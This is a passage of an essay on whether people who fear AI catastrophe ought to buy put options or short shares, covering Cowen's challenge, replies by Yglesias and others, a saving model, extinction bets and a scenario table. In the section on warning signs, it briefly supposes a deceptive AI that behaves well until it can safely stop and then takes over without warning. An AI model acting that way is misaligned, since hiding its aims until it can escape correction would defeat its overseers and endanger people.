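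In *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, Yglesias (2026) defends the worriers differently. They believe that AI will become transformative and that it might then cause human extinction. The extinction risk shapes the policies they want, but the first belief, which optimists share, matters more for investment. For an investor, the opposite of their view is that AI is a bubble. So the tips they have given Yglesias were bullish, such as buying Nvidia or taking a job at Anthropic and being paid partly in shares. Some prominent worriers recommend buying large amounts of call options that pay only if the whole market soars.

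Those calls are not easy bets in Cowen's sense, because buyers of such calls have lost money on average. Buying them does reveal a belief, but optimists share it with worriers. Yglesias predicts that Cowen won't be satisfied, and admits it is a little embarrassing for worriers that their position isn't easier to distinguish from optimism. His reply explains why worriers own shares but, like Chivers's, doesn't explain why they don't also spend half a percent of their money on a put.

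Some people who fear AI have reasons to want more money during an AI boom. Those who expect AI to take their jobs may want AI shares as insurance, like the household in Chen's model. Others plan to donate to safety research, which they think will be most urgent if AI advances quickly. Suppose fast and slow progress are equally likely, a donation does ten times as much good if progress is fast, and AI shares double in that case but halve if progress is slow. A dollar in AI shares then does almost twice as much good on average as a dollar in cash. A put would pay this donor after a crash, perhaps when AI companies had already run out of money and slowed down.

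Holding AI shares also has a drawback for people who want AI development to slow down. When AI executives called for a slowdown in September 2026, chipmakers' shares fell the most. Someone worried about AI who owns Nvidia shares would lose money if the slowdown she wants happened. She might accept that loss as a hedge, since she would also be safer.

### The end times portfolio

"The end times portfolio is long" (November 2024), an essay on the blog Model Thinking, tries to answer this question with a model of saving. *Do negative potential effects of AI imply shorting the market?* (2025) reprints parts of the essay. In the model, an investor divides her money between a safe bond, AI shares and other shares, and decides how much to spend each year. The risk of extinction makes her care less about the future, much as impatience does.

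In this model, her fear of extinction affects how much she saves but not how she divides her savings among investments. Average returns and risks are the same every year, so the best mix is the same whether she expects to live five years or fifty. According to the essay, a higher chance of extinction raises spending, but much less if she is very risk-averse. In the standard solution, a 5% yearly chance of extinction raises her yearly spending by 5% of her wealth if her risk aversion is 1, but by only 1.25% if it is 4.

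The essay also asks when anyone should short the companies that don't make AI. In the standard solution she shorts them only if

μ<sub>2</sub> − r < β × (μ<sub>1</sub> − r)

Here r is the return on the bond, and μ<sub>1</sub> and μ<sub>2</sub> are the expected returns on AI shares and other shares. β is the percentage by which other shares tend to move when AI shares move by 1%. If β is negative and both kinds of share are expected to return more than the bond, the left side is positive and the right side is negative, so she always owns some of both, as the essay says.

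Suppose β is 0.3 and she expects AI shares to beat bonds by 8 percentage points a year. She should own other shares if she expects them to beat bonds by more than 2.4 points, and short them if she expects less. Someone who thinks AI will ruin established companies could easily expect less. She would then short those companies and buy AI shares, and whether she was short the market overall would depend on the sizes of the two positions.

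This is a sound answer to the claim that fear of extinction implies selling shares. It answers the case for puts less completely, because the model's investor cannot buy puts and her shares face no special risk of a crash before extinction. Cowen's disagreement with worriers is mostly about such a crash.

People who fear extinction can act on that fear by saving less, for example by no longer paying into a pension, and this doesn't require anyone else to notice the danger. Cowen asks about "implicit" shorts as well as explicit ones, and saving less is close to an implicit short because the saver ends up owning fewer shares than she otherwise would. The option to save less also weakens his side point that people who buy puts out of savings lose no consumption if the world ends suddenly. That is true only of savings they would never have spent, and someone who expects a sudden end could have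 spent the money on a holiday instead.

### Would anyone else notice in time?

Many people who worry about AI tell Cowen that a deceptive AI would take over without warning, so nobody would sell shares beforehand. He replied in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they are in effect predicting that their own ideas will never spread. He asks why they are so sure now if twenty more years of evidence and argument will not persuade a single extra investor. In August 2026 he added that a person who already sees the takeover coming can hardly claim that nobody else will.

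This is a good argument against people who expect visible signs of danger, such as accidents and cyberattacks. If these persuaded investors that extinction was a serious and lasting risk, share prices could fall a long way. The share that cost 66.7 in earlier examples would lose just over half its value if investors came to expect a 3% risk of extinction every year. Put options would then pay well, perhaps years before anyone died.

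The reply is weaker against people whose fear rests on theory. They may think that a clever AI would behave well until it could safely stop, and that this argument is already as convincing as it will ever be. They would then expect AI to become more capable without misbehaving more visibly. They might expect to persuade too few people to move the market, or expect those they persuade to demand regulation but keep their shares. The S&P 500 fell by only half a percent after the September call for a slowdown, so worry can evidently spread widely without making index puts pay.

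The Strange Loop Canon blogger initially thought Cowen's opponents were wrong, but changed his mind about those who can't say what will happen or when, and who expect no warning, because they have almost nothing to bet on. He adds that their belief is unfalsifiable, which is a fair criticism of the belief but not of their investments.

Cowen also responds to people who don't know which companies to short. He says that if AI would damage only companies they can't identify, the risk is not very systemic. Investors who buy a put on an index don't have to pick companies. But AI can displace workers across the economy without lowering the index.

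### Bets on extinction itself

The economist Bryan Caplan has also challenged people who fear extinction to bet. A bet that pays after extinction is worthless to the winner, so the worrier has to receive the money first. The usual proposal is like a loan, in which a sceptic gives the worrier $100 today and the worrier pays back a larger sum if humanity is still alive in ten years.

At an interest rate of 5%, the sceptic could have turned the $100 into $163 by then, so he wants more than that. Suppose the worrier sees a 50% chance of extinction and could otherwise borrow at the same rate. She would gain on average from any repayment below $326, since she sees only a 50% chance of having to make it. If they agree on $240, both expect to benefit.

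In such a bet, a sceptic gives money up front to someone who fears AI, and she repays him if no catastrophe happens by a deadline. It is hard to make sure she can repay him. If she sets the money aside for the repayment, she gains nothing by receiving it early. If she spends it, the sceptic has made an unsecured loan to someone who doubts that she will be alive when it falls due. They could give her an extra year after the deadline to earn the money, but he would still be trusting her to have it. People may therefore decline these bets more because of the credit risk than because of their views on AI.

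Others have suggested betting on events that would make survival more likely, such as a national moratorium on building data centres. Suppose the worrier expects a 10% chance of a moratorium, and thinks she has a 90% chance of surviving with one and a 50% chance without. A contract that costs $12 and pays $100 if the moratorium passes loses $2 on average. But if she would otherwise have saved the $12, both the $12 and the payout matter to her only if she survives. Her overall chance of surviving is 54%, so the contract costs her about $6.50 on average. The chance that the moratorium passes and she survives is 9%, so the contract returns $9 on average, and she should buy it.

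A contract that pays out if there is an AI moratorium would give worriers a bet they had reason to make. But buying it would not show how afraid they were, because someone who merely thought a moratorium more likely than other people did would buy the same contract. A worrier who wanted to spend the money on preventing disaster might also value it less after a moratorium, if the moratorium had already prevented the disaster.

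### Which fears should lead people to buy puts?

A put is useful only if share prices fall sharply before the worst happens and the holder can still collect and spend the payout.

| | Money is still useful | Money is useless or nobody pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Shares fall sharply first** | AI accidents, cyberattacks or war cause a long slump. Puts pay, and Cowen's argument has force. | A crash comes days before a general collapse. Puts gain on paper, but few people can use the gains. |
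| **Shares do not fall first** | AI takes jobs while profits rise. Puts expire worthless, and AI shares are better insurance. | AI takes over without warning. No ordinary investment helps. |

Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe in the next ten years at 10%, divided equally among the four boxes. Only in the top left box do puts pay her money she can use, and the chance of that outcome is about 0.25% a year. If puts cost what the formula gives at a volatility of 25%, each dollar she spends on them returns about 10 cents on average. Even if she values money four times as much after a crash, the puts are a bad buy, so not owning them is consistent with fearing AI.

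Another person puts the chance of catastrophe at 40% and thinks there is a 75% chance that a catastrophe would begin with a long slump. Together these give a 30% chance of such a slump over ten years, or about 3.5% a year, well above the break-even chance of 2.4%. If she has savings to protect, owning no puts is hard to justify on these estimates. She may not believe her own estimates, or she may never have thought about how to apply them to her savings.

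Cowen's argument is therefore a fair test for people who talk confidently about a series of worsening disasters, but a poor one for people like Chivers, who describe a boom with a small chance of sudden death. A survey of how many worried people own put options would be hard to interpret without also asking them which scenario they had in mind.

### Hypocrisy is not evidence about AI

People who should buy puts and don't may still sincerely fear AI. Many people never write a will even though they know they need one. Others may think they can help reduce the danger rather than only insure against it. Someone who gives up $100,000 a year in salary to work on AI safety gives up at least ten times what Cowen asks worriers to spend on puts, and that should count as evidence of what she believes. Strange Loop Canon also mentions that people can stake time and reputation when no financial bet fits.

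Cowen suspects that people who worry about AI have a social motive. In his August follow-up on Marginal Revolution, he imagines them rejecting a mundane forecast, such as $100 billion in extra cybersecurity costs, because a more dramatic fear holds their group together. He says he generally dislikes this kind of psychoanalysis, and his only evidence for the motive is the number of mistakes he finds in their replies. People with no views about AI commonly make the same mistakes.

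Even if he is right about their motives, that tells us little about AI. If a geologist lives on a fault line without earthquake insurance, the risk of an earthquake there is no lower. His choice matters only to people who were relying on his word instead of his measurements. Similarly, if someone raised her estimate of the risk from AI from 5% to 10% because the people warning about it seemed confident, learning that none of them meant it should return her estimate to 5%, not to zero.
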